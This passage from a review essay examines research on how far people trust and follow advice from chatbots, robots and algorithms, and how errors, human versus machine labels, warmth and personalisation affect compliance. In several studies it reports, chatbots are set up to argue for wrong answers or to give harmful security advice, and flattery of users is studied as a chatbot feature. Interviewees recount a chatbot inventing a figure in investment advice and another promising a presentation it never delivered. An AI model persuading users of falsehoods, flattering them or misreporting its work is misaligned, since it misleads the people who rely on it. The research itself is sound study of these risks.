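This probably explains much of the conflict between the studies. Without feedback, people can still judge an adviser on subjects they know fairly well, because they can roughly substitute their own knowledge for the correct answers. Jones and colleagues' design removed that substitute. A good cook might notice that a chatbot gives poor recipes, but would have no such check on its tax advice. Judging by agreement seems common with machines too. Ahn and colleagues cite work by Lu and Yin in which people used agreement to gauge a model's reliability when feedback was limited. If users are wrong more often than right,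 judging by agreement will lead them to favor the worse adviser.

### Limits and a better test

The students in Jones and colleagues' first three experiments all attended one American university and were about 21 on average. They had five conversations in a single sitting, and in Experiment 1 a typical conversation lasted little more than a minute. They earned nothing extra for correct answers, so they had no strong reason to argue or look for inconsistencies. Small payments might not have changed much, since Yin and colleagues found that a bonus of ten cents per correct answer had no effect, but people could behave differently when deciding about a mortgage or medical treatment. The researchers measured beliefs immediately after each conversation, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted.

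The chatbot was also unusual, because ordinary assistants are rarely wrong every time and most of their errors are probably accidental. Results from GPT-4.5 may not hold for newer models. GPT-5, used in the fourth experiment, flattered people much less and never gave up its assigned position. Feedback in these experiments was either immediate and authoritative or absent, while most people get something in between, such as a recipe that fails or a colleague who questions a figure.

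A study that settled the question would follow adults for several weeks as they used an assistant for real work with checkable answers, and would pay them for good work. Researchers would randomly assign each participant a system that is right 60, 80 or 95 per cent of the time, and feedback that comes immediately, a week later or never. Before the first answer and at intervals afterwards, they would ask participants how accurate they expected the system to be and how sure they were. Some participants would answer each question twice with no advice, to show how often people change their minds unprompted.

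If people without feedback came to follow the 95 per cent system more than the 60 per cent one, that would mean ordinary use teaches them enough, and that the results of Jones and colleagues depend on short sessions and evenly balanced agreement. If neither their expectations nor their reliance changed, the learning view could still be right about how trust forms, but people would lack the evidence to learn from. The strongest evidence against the learning view would be if people correctly lowered their expectations of the 60 per cent system but still followed it just as often.

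## Whether stated trust predicts compliance

If trust makes people comply, those who say they trust an adviser should be more likely to follow it. In the plant experiments, operators broadly did use the controllers they trusted. Newer studies with robots and chatbots have found a weaker link between stated trust and compliance, and sometimes none. The result depends a lot on what the researchers asked, because a person can trust other people or chatbots in general without trusting a particular answer.

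### General trust and early choices

Gurney and colleagues tested the 12-item trust inventory on data from three earlier experiments, in which people searched buildings with a simulated robot. The robot entered each building first, looked for threats with its sensors, and advised the participant whether to put on protective gear. The gear always worked but took a little time to put on. Participants who met a threat without it "died" in the simulation and lost much more time.

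Participants filled in the inventory before their first mission. Nine of its items concern whether other people are kind, honest and competent, three concern how readily the respondent trusts new acquaintances, and none mentions machines.

The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often participants later complied if they scored one point higher on the inventory or if they followed the robot's first recommendation.

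| Participants | One point higher on the inventory | Followed the first recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 198 online workers | +0.7 | +8.6 |
| 49 West Point cadets | +0.4 | +4.3 |
| 148 online workers | −5.2 | +11.5 |

The inventory's effects in the first two groups are too small to distinguish from zero. In the third group, more trusting people complied less. Because the columns use different units, it is fairer to compare the share of variation each measure explains. In the first group, the inventory explained an extra 0.2 per cent of the variation in later compliance, and the first choice about 3 per cent. In the third, the inventory explained almost 6 per cent, though the relationship was negative, and the first choice 8.5 per cent.

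In the third group, people's reaction to an error predicted compliance better than their stated trust did. The robot made the same mistakes for everyone, starting in the sixth building. Participants who followed its next recommendation after that first mistake complied about 19 percentage points more often in the remaining 38 buildings than those who did not.

The inventory's creators expected it to matter most at the start, before people have any experience to rely on. Gurney and colleagues also found that it did not predict the first choice in any of the three groups.

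They suggest that early behaviour may reveal a person's real predisposition to trust better than a questionnaire does. That is possible, but people can also behave consistently for other reasons. A cautious participant who wears the gear in every building will comply whenever the robot recommends it, whatever they think of the robot. The results are a good reason not to use a general trust questionnaire to predict compliance. They are much weaker evidence about whether trust in the robot itself mattered, because the inventory did not measure it.

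### Following a robot that had just failed

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) gave people a reason to distrust a particular robot and watched whether they followed it. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, 42 volunteers, most of them students, followed an "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room without knowing what the research was about. For some, the robot went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

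While the volunteers were in the conference room, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot pointing them to an exit at the back of the building. They could also have left the way they came in, which was marked with exit signs.

Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it for more instructions, and three left by the marked exit. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

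Afterwards, most participants said that following the robot meant they trusted it. The researchers suggest that the robot had become an authority figure that people were more inclined to trust under time pressure. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

One objection is that the volunteers did not believe the fire was real. The smoke appeared during a robot experiment at a university, so some may have guessed that it was part of the study and played along, or trusted the researchers not to put them in danger. Wagner, who worked on the 2016 experiment, accepts in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) that researchers can't assume laboratory results will hold in a real emergency.

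Later evidence partly answers the objection. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning during another robot experiment, and the robot offered to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95 per cent followed it. But these participants also knew they were in a study, and the experiment didn't test whether people would follow a robot that had just failed, which would be harder to explain.

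It is also possible that the failures in 2016 did not lower trust in the robot's emergency guidance. Volunteers who had just walked into smoke could reasonably have hoped that a robot unable to find a conference room still had an up-to-date map of the fire exits.

In online experiments reported in *Zombies in the Loop?*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022) gave participants an ethical dilemma and advice from an algorithm. The advice influenced participants even when they had been given information about the algorithm that should have made them distrust it. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people trust AI too much, but this assumes that people who use advice trust its source. Someone might think badly of an algorithm and still find its recommendation sensible, especially on a dilemma where thoughtful people disagree.

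### Chatbot advice that users doubted

Lit and colleagues had 15 participants set up a work laptop with a chatbot's help and rate their trust in it after each task, so their ratings can be compared with what they did on its advice. The five tasks covered passwords, the firewall, antivirus software, encryption and the screen lock. The chatbot gave good advice on the first three tasks and bad advice on the last two. For example, it recommended using passwords of three or four characters and running several antivirus programs at once.

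The researchers classified participants as distrusting the bad chatbot on 17 tasks and trusting it on 11, yet participants used its bad advice on 16 of the 30 tasks. Four participants gave it very low ratings and still completed the task, while five gave it low ratings and did not follow it. One of these four had repeatedly asked the chatbot how to make a secure password, got only suggestions such as "hope" and "dream", and ended up with a password based on a name and a pet.

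One participant also trusted the chatbot without complying. They rated it as trustworthy on encryption but ignored its advice to leave the laptop unencrypted, and then had it explain how to encrypt the drive.

Some participants seem to have rated the chatbot more on its directions around Windows than on its advice. One participant who refused to disable the screen lock still raised their rating from two to three, apparently because the chatbot had correctly explained where to find the setting. Someone who wanted to mislead users could exploit this, since accurate directions are easy to supply alongside harmful advice.

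There are several reasons to be careful with these results:

- The written instructions told participants to complete each task on the basis of the chatbot's advice, and they had no internet access. One participant said they trusted the chatbot because they had been told to use it.
- When a participant chose the middle rating, the researchers used the participant's actions, among other evidence, to classify them as trusting or distrusting. The measure of trust is therefore not fully independent of compliance.
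- The counts conflict. Lit and colleagues also report that eight people followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it, which would make at least 20 tasks, not 16.

The study was a controlled experiment, but it had no group that used the good chatbot throughout. It shows convincingly that some doubters comply, though 15 people are too few to estimate how often.

Interviews suggest that in everyday life, too, people use chatbots they distrust. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, drawing on diaries, interviews and visits to their homes and offices. An American medical student kept using a chatbot as before after it invented a key figure in investment advice he had asked for. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place", he said.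 A business owner thought her chatbot had helped her so much in other ways that she kept using it even after it promised her a presentation for investors and then failed to produce it ten hours before the meeting.

A person can consult a chatbot every day and reject half of what it recommends, so continued use is not the same as compliance. The researchers, several of whom work at Google, also recruited only daily users, so anyone who had given up on chatbots after a bad error would not have been in the study.

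### Whether people who trust a chatbot check it less

*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 people, most of them students and daily chatbot users, and found almost no correlation (0.01) between how much they said they trust a chatbot's answers and how much they said they double-check information before acting on it. About 37 per cent agreed that they generally trust the answers, and 67 per cent said they double-check. If distrust leads people to check advice, users who trust a chatbot should check it less.

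The lack of a link is less certain than that figure suggests. When Pyae removed five people who gave the same response to every question, the correlation became −0.12, with a margin of error from −0.28 to +0.04. So trusting users may check slightly less, but probably not much less, at least among people like those in the study.

The survey relied on people's own accounts of checking, which may overstate how much they check because many people like to think they are careful. Two opposite effects might also cancel out. Some people may stop checking because they trust a chatbot, while others trust it because they have checked it many times and found it right. People who check may also still comply, because someone who finds an answer confirmed will follow it.

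A far larger survey of the general public, reported in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), found a gap between trust and use. Of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, about 66 per cent said they used AI regularly but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it, so at least a fifth used it regularly without being willing to trust it. Among employees who used AI at work, about two thirds said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. Some of this use needs little trust, however, because people can easily judge the output themselves, as when they ask for ten possible titles for a talk.

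### Why trust and compliance can diverge

When people rate their general trust in an adviser, they are judging hundreds of possible answers at once, but they decide whether to comply with each answer separately. Lit and colleagues' participants mostly rejected a chatbot's advice to disable the screen lock, because they could see the risk of leaving a laptop open. More of them accepted its advice to run several antivirus programs, because extra protection sounds sensible. A single rating of the chatbot would not have shown this difference. Gurney and colleagues make a related point about their inventory, citing Lee and See's observation that overall trust does not reliably match trust in specific functions.

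When people are asked about their trust can affect their answers too. Jones and colleagues and Sah and colleagues collected ratings after people had received the advice, so annoyance at bad advice may have lowered them. Asking afterwards can also raise ratings. A volunteer who has just followed a robot through a smoky building may say they trusted it because that makes sense of what they did.

The correlation between trust and compliance can also be weak because trust hardly varies among the people in a study. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 in the general public, but researchers recruit only regular users, whose trust varies half as much. Even if trust affects each person's behaviour in the same way, the correlation in the study will be only about 0.28. In Pyae's survey, 47 per cent of people chose the midpoint of the trust scale. Compliance can also vary too little. When 37 of 42 people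 follow a robot, a questionnaire can do little to separate those who follow from those who don't.

Finally, people may doubt the advice but have nothing better, like the participant in Lit and colleagues' study who had never configured a firewall.

To see the effect on averages, suppose five users rate their trust in an adviser and their confidence in their own answer, both from 0 to 100. Each follows the adviser if their trust is higher than their confidence. They then read about some of the adviser's past errors, and everyone's trust falls by 30 points.

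| User | Confidence in own answer | Trust before | Trust after | Follows before | Follows after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 90 | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 40 | 80 | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 20 | 70 | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| D | 10 | 60 | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| E | 80 | 50 | 20 | No | No |
| **Average or total** | 36 | 70 | 40 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Average trust falls from 70 to 40, but compliance does not change. Every choice in the table still depends on trust, and user B would stop following the advice if trust fell by another 15 points. A researcher who looked only at the bottom row might wrongly conclude that trust is irrelevant.

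For this reason, steady compliance after a fall in trust is only weak evidence that people comply for reasons other than trust. The lottery experiments by Sah and colleagues are stronger evidence, because compliance rose as trust fell, which no rule of this kind can produce.

### Which view gains

The view that people follow machines without trusting them gains the most support. In Lit and colleagues' study, participants who marked advice as untrustworthy still followed it, so trust in an answer is not necessary for compliance. But this falls well short of showing that trust makes no difference, and these participants had little other information to use.

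The evidence for the learning view is mixed. In the evacuation experiment, failures that people had watched a few minutes earlier made little difference. The view can explain this only if the volunteers treated finding a room and finding an exit as separate skills. But the version of the view that includes self-confidence easily explains the firewall case.

The findings support the leader view least. People who think that others are kind and honest did not follow the robot more than other participants did. This is evidence against only a crude version of the view, in which people simply carry over to machines their habits of trusting other people. A fairer test would measure what people thought of that particular robot's intentions, or its makers' intentions, before it gave any advice.

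### Changing trust alone

A correlation between trust and compliance doesn't show that trust causes compliance, because how confident, busy or cautious people are may affect both. Varying the machine's performance doesn't show it either, because this changes the quality of the advice along with people's trust in it. Ingram (2023), in *Calibrating trust between humans and artificial intelligence systems*, measured trust and compliance separately while people worked with an image classifier whose performance varied. In a design like this, people may comply less when performance drops simply because more of the advice looks wrong.

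An experiment could avoid this by giving everyone the same advice and randomly varying what they learn about the adviser beforehand. Half the participants might read a true account of cases the system handled well, and the other half a true account of cases it handled badly. Before showing any advice, the researchers would ask participants how much they trust the system for this particular task. They would ask only some of them, in case answering affects what people do next.

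The experiment would then need a penalty for following wrong advice. Participants could stake part of their earnings on each final answer, with the option of paying a small fee to look the answer up. Being able to look it up would give doubters a real alternative, which Lit and colleagues' participants lacked. Participants would decide in private, to keep out the social pressure that Sah and colleagues found.

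If reading a bad account of the adviser lowered trust by 20 points on a 100-point scale and compliance by 5 percentage points, each point of trust lost would reduce compliance by about a quarter of a percentage point. This estimate is valid only if the account affects compliance solely through trust. Reading about errors might make people more careful in general, so the researchers should also test whether participants became warier of a second adviser that the account did not mention.

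Such an experiment needs many more participants than most of the experiments above. It would need roughly 390 in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in compliance from 60 to 50 per cent, and about four times as many to detect a fall of 5 percentage points.

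## Whether people trust machines more or less than other people

People follow chatbots that have misled them, but they might treat a human adviser the same way. Researchers have tried to compare the two for decades, and two well-known sets of experiments seem to contradict each other. Experiments published in 2015 found that people avoid a forecasting formula after seeing it make mistakes, an effect called algorithm aversion. Others published in 2019 found algorithm appreciation, meaning that people give advice more weight when they think an algorithm produced it.

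### Betting against a better forecaster

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to act as business-school admissions officers. Participants read facts about past applicants, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted each applicant's eventual percentile rank among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same kinds of facts.

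In the first stage, one group made predictions for 15 students and saw how accurate those predictions were. Another group saw only the model's predictions and the true results, a third saw both their own predictions and the model's, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students. The bonus was a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the true result.

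The model was the better bet. It would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions. Yet people who had seen it perform bet on it less often than people who had not. Across all five studies in the paper, 83 per cent of those who saw both forecasters saw the model do better, and even they were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it at work. (In one of the smaller studies, chance could explain that last difference.)

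The result also held when participants ranked American states by their number of departing air passengers, a task on which their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Seeing their own errors, by contrast, did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who makes the same mistake.

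### The same number under two labels

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) ran judge-adviser experiments in which everyone received the same advice and only its label changed. In the first, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. They then saw an estimate of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164), described either as the average of earlier participants' estimates or as the result of an algorithm's calculations on those estimates. Both descriptions were true, because taking an average is a simple algorithm.

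The table shows the average weight of advice under each label.

| Task | Participants | Labelled as human | Labelled as algorithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Predict songs' positions in the charts | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict how someone would rate a possible date | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Guess a person's weight, with a single person as the human adviser | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

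In the last of these experiments, another 52 people could choose their adviser, and 39 chose the algorithm. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through the mailing list of a society for the study of decision making, to predict the results of the dating experiment. On average, they expected people to prefer the human advice.

Participants may have inferred something about the quality of the advice from its label. In the song experiment, one group read that the forecast combined the views of 275 other participants, while the other read only that "an algorithm" had estimated it. Someone in the second group could reasonably suppose that the algorithm had used sales figures. So the results show that people expected an algorithm to be more accurate than a crowd, which is a little different from preferring an algorithm when they expect both to be equally accurate.

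### Why the two findings differ

Comparing the designs resolves much of the conflict. Participants in the experiments by Logg and colleagues never saw the algorithm make a mistake. Nor did the people in the 2015 studies who skipped the first stage, and as Logg and colleagues point out, those people chose the model more often than the human. Both papers therefore found that people favoured an algorithm they had not seen fail. The 2015 paper makes a narrower claim than the one later writers often cite it for, that people dislike algorithms in general.

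Seeing errors does not always have this effect. In a 1999 experiment by Dijkstra, people continued to agree with a computer "expert system" more than with a human even after they saw the system err.

The studies also differ in whose judgement participants could choose instead of the machine's. Most participants in the 2015 studies had to choose between the model and themselves, and people tend to give their own judgement too much weight whoever advises them. Logg and colleagues tested this with 403 people on the airline task, without showing anyone how the model had performed. Participants preferred the algorithm less strongly over their own estimate than over another person's. Similarly, the 354 participants in Dietvorst's fourth study, who chose between the model and a stranger, were more willing to bet on the model than people were when they could bet on themselves. But seeing the model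 perform still made them less willing to bet on it, so preferring one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation.

A 2020 review by Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl, *Why Are We Averse Towards Algorithms?*, found that people were more averse to an algorithm when the alternative was their own judgement or that of someone they knew, and less averse when it was an anonymous stranger's. People were also more averse when the human was an expert, and when the algorithm made the decision instead of advising on it.

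The user's own expertise can matter too. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, national security professionals who make forecasts for a living relied less on algorithmic advice than ordinary participants did, which made them less accurate.

The experiments also measured different things, so the same person could look averse to algorithms in one and appreciative of them in another. The 2015 studies made people choose one forecaster for all the remaining rounds, whereas the weight of advice allows a compromise. Suppose a participant guesses that the person in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, and is then given advice of 163. If they give the advice a weight of 0.45 when it comes from an algorithm and 0.30 when it comes from other people, they will move to 152 pounds for the algorithm and 149 for the people. This counts as algorithm appreciation. But both answers are still closer to 143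 than to 163, so if the participant had to choose between their own guess and the algorithm's, they might well keep their own.

It also means that people can appreciate an algorithm and still rely on it too little. The advice of 163 pounds was the average of 415 people's guesses, so people should have given it much more than half the weight.

It is less clear that trust depends on how subjective the task seems. Older studies found that people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's, and that people imagining themselves as patients followed a doctor's advice to have an operation more often than a computer's. Yet labelling advice as algorithmic made people rely on it more even when they were predicting romantic attraction. One possible reason is that they were predicting a stranger's taste. A friend who recommends a film knows something about the person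 they are advising, and the computer in the older studies may not have.

These differences make it hard to settle the question by counting studies. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) wrote in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* that most studies had found aversion. But such a count combines studies that compare a formula with a doctor and studies that compare a formula with the participant's own guess.

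### Human advisers against GPT-5

The algorithms in these experiments only supplied numbers and could not argue. In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared human advisers with a chatbot running on GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025. They recruited American adults online, of whom 263 made the decisions and 123 acted as the human advisers. Decision-makers read only that they would talk to "an advisor".

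The human advisers first answered the same puzzles themselves. They then received the same instructions as GPT-5, to persuade the other person of an assigned answer, which about half the time was one they had originally rejected. As in the first experiment, decision-makers received feedback, and the adviser always disagreed with them on the fifth and last question. This time, every adviser had been right on either all or half of the earlier questions. Decision-makers began the last question about 90 per cent confident, although half of them were wrong.

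Across all five questions, decision-makers' final answers matched GPT-5's 83 per cent of the time and the human adviser's 65 per cent. Both figures include questions on which they had agreed with the adviser from the start, which the table excludes.

| Adviser | First question | Last question, after being right half the time | Last question, after being always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 50% | 45% | 51% |
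| GPT-5 | 83% | 55% | 90% |

GPT-5 was well ahead of human advisers on the first question, before either had a track record. Compared with a mixed record, a perfect one raised GPT-5's success on the last question by 35 points, but raised a human adviser's by only six. The six-point effect has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, so it could easily be chance, but a good record may also have helped human advisers more than it appears. Even so, the difference between the two effects was statistically significant.

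Sixty-six of the 140 people advised by GPT-5 had first waited for a human partner. The researchers moved them to GPT-5 when nobody became available within three minutes. Leaving those people out did not change the main results.

### What the chatbot did better

These figures do not by themselves show that people trust machines more than each other. The researchers did not identify the advisers, but 94 per cent of the people advised by GPT-5 correctly judged afterwards that it was an AI system. They could probably tell from how fast it typed. Both kinds of adviser left about half a minute between messages, but GPT-5's messages were about four times as long, with a median of 237 characters compared with 56 for the human advisers.

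GPT-5 also argued better. It used mathematics in 59 per cent of its conversations, compared with 13 per cent for human advisers. When the assigned answer was correct, GPT-5 made a false statement in about 5 per cent of conversations, compared with 35 per cent for human advisers. One human adviser claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. A decision-maker who heard this would have had little reason to think the adviser knew much about the subject, even after learning that the adviser's answer was right.

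Jones and colleagues suggest that human advisers may have gained so little trust from a perfect record because their weak explanations offset the benefit of being right. Another possible reason is that people expect a machine to behave consistently, so they treat its past answers as a better guide to its next one.

Human advisers were also less willing or able to defend answers they thought were wrong. On the last question, they succeeded only 26 per cent of the time when arguing for a false answer they had rejected themselves. In about 9 per cent of all their conversations, they made no real attempt to argue for the assigned answer.

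The comparison is therefore between GPT-5 and strangers with no particular knowledge of physics or probability. We can infer little from it about how people would choose between a chatbot and a doctor. But expertise may not close the gap between people and models, at least in persuasion. Jones and colleagues cite experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in which language models changed people's political opinions as effectively as professional political consultants did.

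### The effect of the label alone

One result from the experiment comes closer to separating the effect of what people thought of the source from the effect of what it wrote. Decision-makers with a human adviser all read messages written by people, but they could not tell what they were talking to, and 53 per cent thought it was an AI system. The success rates for those who thought so and those who did not were 51 and 47 per cent, a difference well within what chance would produce. If trust in machines as such had produced GPT-5's advantage, those who thought they were talking to a machine should have been easier to persuade.

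However, the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, and people may have formed them partly from the quality of the arguments. With 123 people, the comparison could also miss an effect of about 15 points. Still, the belief alone seems unlikely to account for the 33-point gap on the first question.

Experiments that attach different labels to identical material avoid the first of these problems, but their results differ in direction. In work by Sun and colleagues, cited in Chu and Huang's *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), people gave higher trust ratings to content labelled as human-written than to the same content labelled as AI-generated, as did language models asked to judge it. Logg and colleagues found the opposite, and other experiments support their finding. People estimating the size of a crowd in a photograph relied more on advice supposedly from an algorithm trained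 on 5,000 images than on the supposed average guess of 5,000 people.

The results may differ because the label means something different in each case. An "algorithm" that estimates a weight or counts a crowd sounds like a measuring instrument, and people have good reasons to prefer an instrument to guesswork. The same label on a piece of prose may suggest that nobody checked it or takes responsibility for it. The experiments also measured different things, trust ratings in one case and how much weight people gave the advice in the other.

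In experiments by Logg and colleagues, labels on numerical advice changed the weight of advice by 0.12 to 0.16. That effect is sizeable, but it isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's advantage in conversation. A direct comparison would need messages from both GPT-5 and human advisers, each randomly labelled as coming from a person or a machine.

### Whether people judge a machine's errors more harshly

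Confidence ratings from the 2015 studies support the idea that errors reduce trust in machines more than trust in people, though less strongly than the paper's title suggests. Participants rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. The human forecaster was the participant in the first study and a stranger in the fourth.

| Study | Confidence in | Saw neither forecaster perform | Saw only this forecaster | Saw both |
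|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model | 3.04 | 2.49 | 2.63 |
| 1 | Oneself | 2.70 | 2.47 | 2.66 |
| 4 | The model | 3.30 | 2.86 | 2.87 |
| 4 | A stranger | 3.11 | 2.79 | 2.97 |

People who saw only the model's forecasts lost about twice as much confidence in it as people who saw only their own forecasts lost in themselves. But when the human forecaster was a stranger, seeing only that person's errors lowered confidence by 0.32, not far short of the 0.44 for the model. Some of the apparent harshness towards machines is therefore leniency towards oneself. People who saw both forecasters still lost more confidence in the model than in the stranger, which is harder to explain that way.

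High expectations probably explain part of this. In the larger of the two airline studies, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves about 17. The true figures were six and two. After seeing a forecaster perform, people roughly halved their estimates for both, so the estimate for the model, which started higher, fell by more.

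The updating rule produces the same pattern without any prejudice against machines. Suppose someone expects a machine to be right 80 per cent of the time and a person 50 per cent, and starts with Beta(8, 2) for the machine and Beta(5, 5) for the person. After each makes four errors, the estimate for the machine falls 23 points to 57 per cent (8/14), and the estimate for the person falls 14 points to 36 per cent (5/14). The machine's estimate falls further but is still higher than the person's.

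People may also have reason to infer more from a machine's mistake than from a person's. Participants in the 2015 studies thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If a forecaster can't improve, its past errors are a better guide to its future performance. It was fair to assume that a fixed formula couldn't improve, but that may not apply to a chatbot whose maker keeps updating it.

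Expectations about the model's accuracy don't fully explain why seeing it perform put people off, however. Among participants in the larger airline study who thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect predictions, 55 per cent bet on it if they had seen it perform, compared with 63 per cent if they had not. The difference is only eight points.

People's trust in a decision aid depends on the kind of errors it makes as well as the number. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues ran experiments in which 901 people guessed ages from photographs, predicted whether defendants would reoffend, or predicted the outcomes of speed dates. Some used an aid that was wrong on cases most people find difficult, while others used an equally accurate aid that was wrong on easy ones. After a practice round with feedback, people thought the first kind of aid was more accurate, and they were more likely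 to take its advice when it disagreed with them.

This looks like a penalty for errors that no human would make, and it may be one. But the same behaviour can be sensible. Suppose a person gets 60 questions out of 100 right and the aid gets 84. If the aid's 16 errors all fall on questions the person also gets wrong, the two disagree on 24 questions, and the aid is right every time. If its errors all fall on questions the person gets right, they disagree on 56, and the aid is right on only 40 of them, or 71 per cent. A person should therefore give way more readily to the aid that makes human-like mistakes. (The other aid still had more influence overall, because it disagreed with people more often.)

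GPT-5 did much worse with a mixed record than with a perfect one, whereas human advisers did not. This fits the claim that machines lose more influence than people do when they make errors, but it doesn't show that people held GPT-5 to an unfair standard. After being wrong on two questions out of four, GPT-5 still won 55 per cent of disagreements, about the same share as human advisers with a perfect record.

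## Whether warmth, flattery and personalisation increase compliance

GPT-5 won more disagreements than human advisers did in Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, but it also wrote more and argued better, so the result says little about whether a chatbot's manner matters. The leader view predicts that a friendly adviser will influence people more than a curt one even when both are equally accurate. Researchers have since varied three features of a chatbot's manner:

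- Warmth is a friendly tone, which experimenters create with greetings, compliments and emojis.
- Flattery is undeserved approval of the user's actions, opinions or character. Researchers who study chatbots usually call it sycophancy.
- Personalisation is the use of information about the user, such as their job or what they said yesterday.

Warmth, flattery and personalisation could make people like a chatbot more, return to it more often, or do what it recommends. One effect does not imply another, since people can enjoy a friend's company and still ignore that friend's financial advice.

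### The same arguments in a warmer tone

In the flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues, a chatbot running on GPT-5.4 gave every participant the same pre-written arguments against the experts. The warm versions opened by praising the participant's question and added emojis. Some versions explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies, which Yazan and colleagues call contextualisation. A quarter of the participants got both warmth and contextualisation, and a quarter got neither.

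The researchers measured persuasion by how far participants' confidence in the experts fell on a 100-point scale. Compared with the plain chatbot, adding either warmth or contextualisation alone made the fall about 7 points smaller, while adding both made little difference. Between 54 and 60 per cent of the people who had first approved the budget later rejected it, whichever version they talked to. Neither feature had a detectable effect on trust.

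The evidence that each feature backfires on its own is weak. Both effects were only just significant, and neither remained significant once the researchers controlled for the length and readability of the answers. The analogies added about 21 words but no new information about the budget, so they may have diluted the arguments. A safer conclusion is that neither feature gave the chatbot a large advantage. A modest advantage is still possible, because only about 70 people in each group had first approved the budget, which leaves a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points either way when comparing the warm versions with the neutral ones.

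Participants also rated the neutral chatbot above the midpoint for warmth, so the experiment compared a fairly friendly chatbot with a friendlier one. It can't show how people would respond to a curt one.

### Personal advice two weeks later

The flood barrier was fictional, so participants had nothing to lose by changing their minds. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied decisions in people's own lives. Most of their 2,302 participants in the United Kingdom spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed personal matters said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group.

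People followed advice about health most often (73 per cent), then relationships (70.5 per cent) and careers (64.8 per cent). All three rates are below the overall 75.6 per cent, so the two analyses probably counted participants differently. People were most likely to follow advice on moderately severe problems, but 62 per cent said they had followed it even on the most severe ones.

The researchers also had a language model estimate the stakes of each piece of advice from how consequential, reversible and time-consuming it was. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, which Luettgau and colleagues take as a sign that users don't adjust their reliance to the possible consequences. This would be more worrying if the advice had been bad, but a separate model checked every message and replaced harmful ones, and the researchers found that only 0.09 per cent had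 been potentially harmful. Following sound advice on a serious matter is not a mistake, though the experiment can't show whether people would have noticed unsound advice.

These rates are entirely self-reported. Someone who already planned to ask their manager for a rise could truthfully report following advice to do so, and others may have said they followed advice to please the researchers. People were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which counts slightly against the idea that they only reported what they would have done anyway.

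Following the advice did not make people noticeably better off. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem reported slightly lower well-being than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported higher well-being than people who didn't, but this was just as true of those who had talked about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to make changes both follow advice and feel better.

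The experiment also tested personalisation by giving half of the people who discussed a personal matter a chatbot that could see their demographic details, their answers to well-being questionnaires, and what they had written about the problem. In that group, 77.7 per cent said they followed the advice, compared with 73.6 per cent of the others. The effect is small, and its margin of error only just excludes zero.

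People may have followed personalised advice more often because it was better, rather than because of the manner in which it was given. Luettgau and colleagues think this is a likely explanation. For example, a chatbot that knows someone works night shifts can suggest a sleep routine that they could keep to. By contrast, Yazan and colleagues kept the arguments identical, changed only the analogies, and found no gain.

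### Five days with a chatbot that knows its user

A single conversation may be too short for personalisation to have much effect. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, therefore had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, compared three versions:

- a chatbot that knew nothing about the user and forgot each conversation
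- a chatbot with a summary of the user's earlier conversations
- a chatbot with a profile of the user from a long survey about their life, hobbies and personality.

Participants rated both of the informed chatbots as much more personalised, but did not feel any closer to them. After the last session, the researchers tested over-reliance by having participants list other uses for a household object with the chatbot's help. Some of the chatbot's suggestions were impossible, and participants believed that part of their bonus depended on listing plausible uses. Those with personalised chatbots accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the other participants did.

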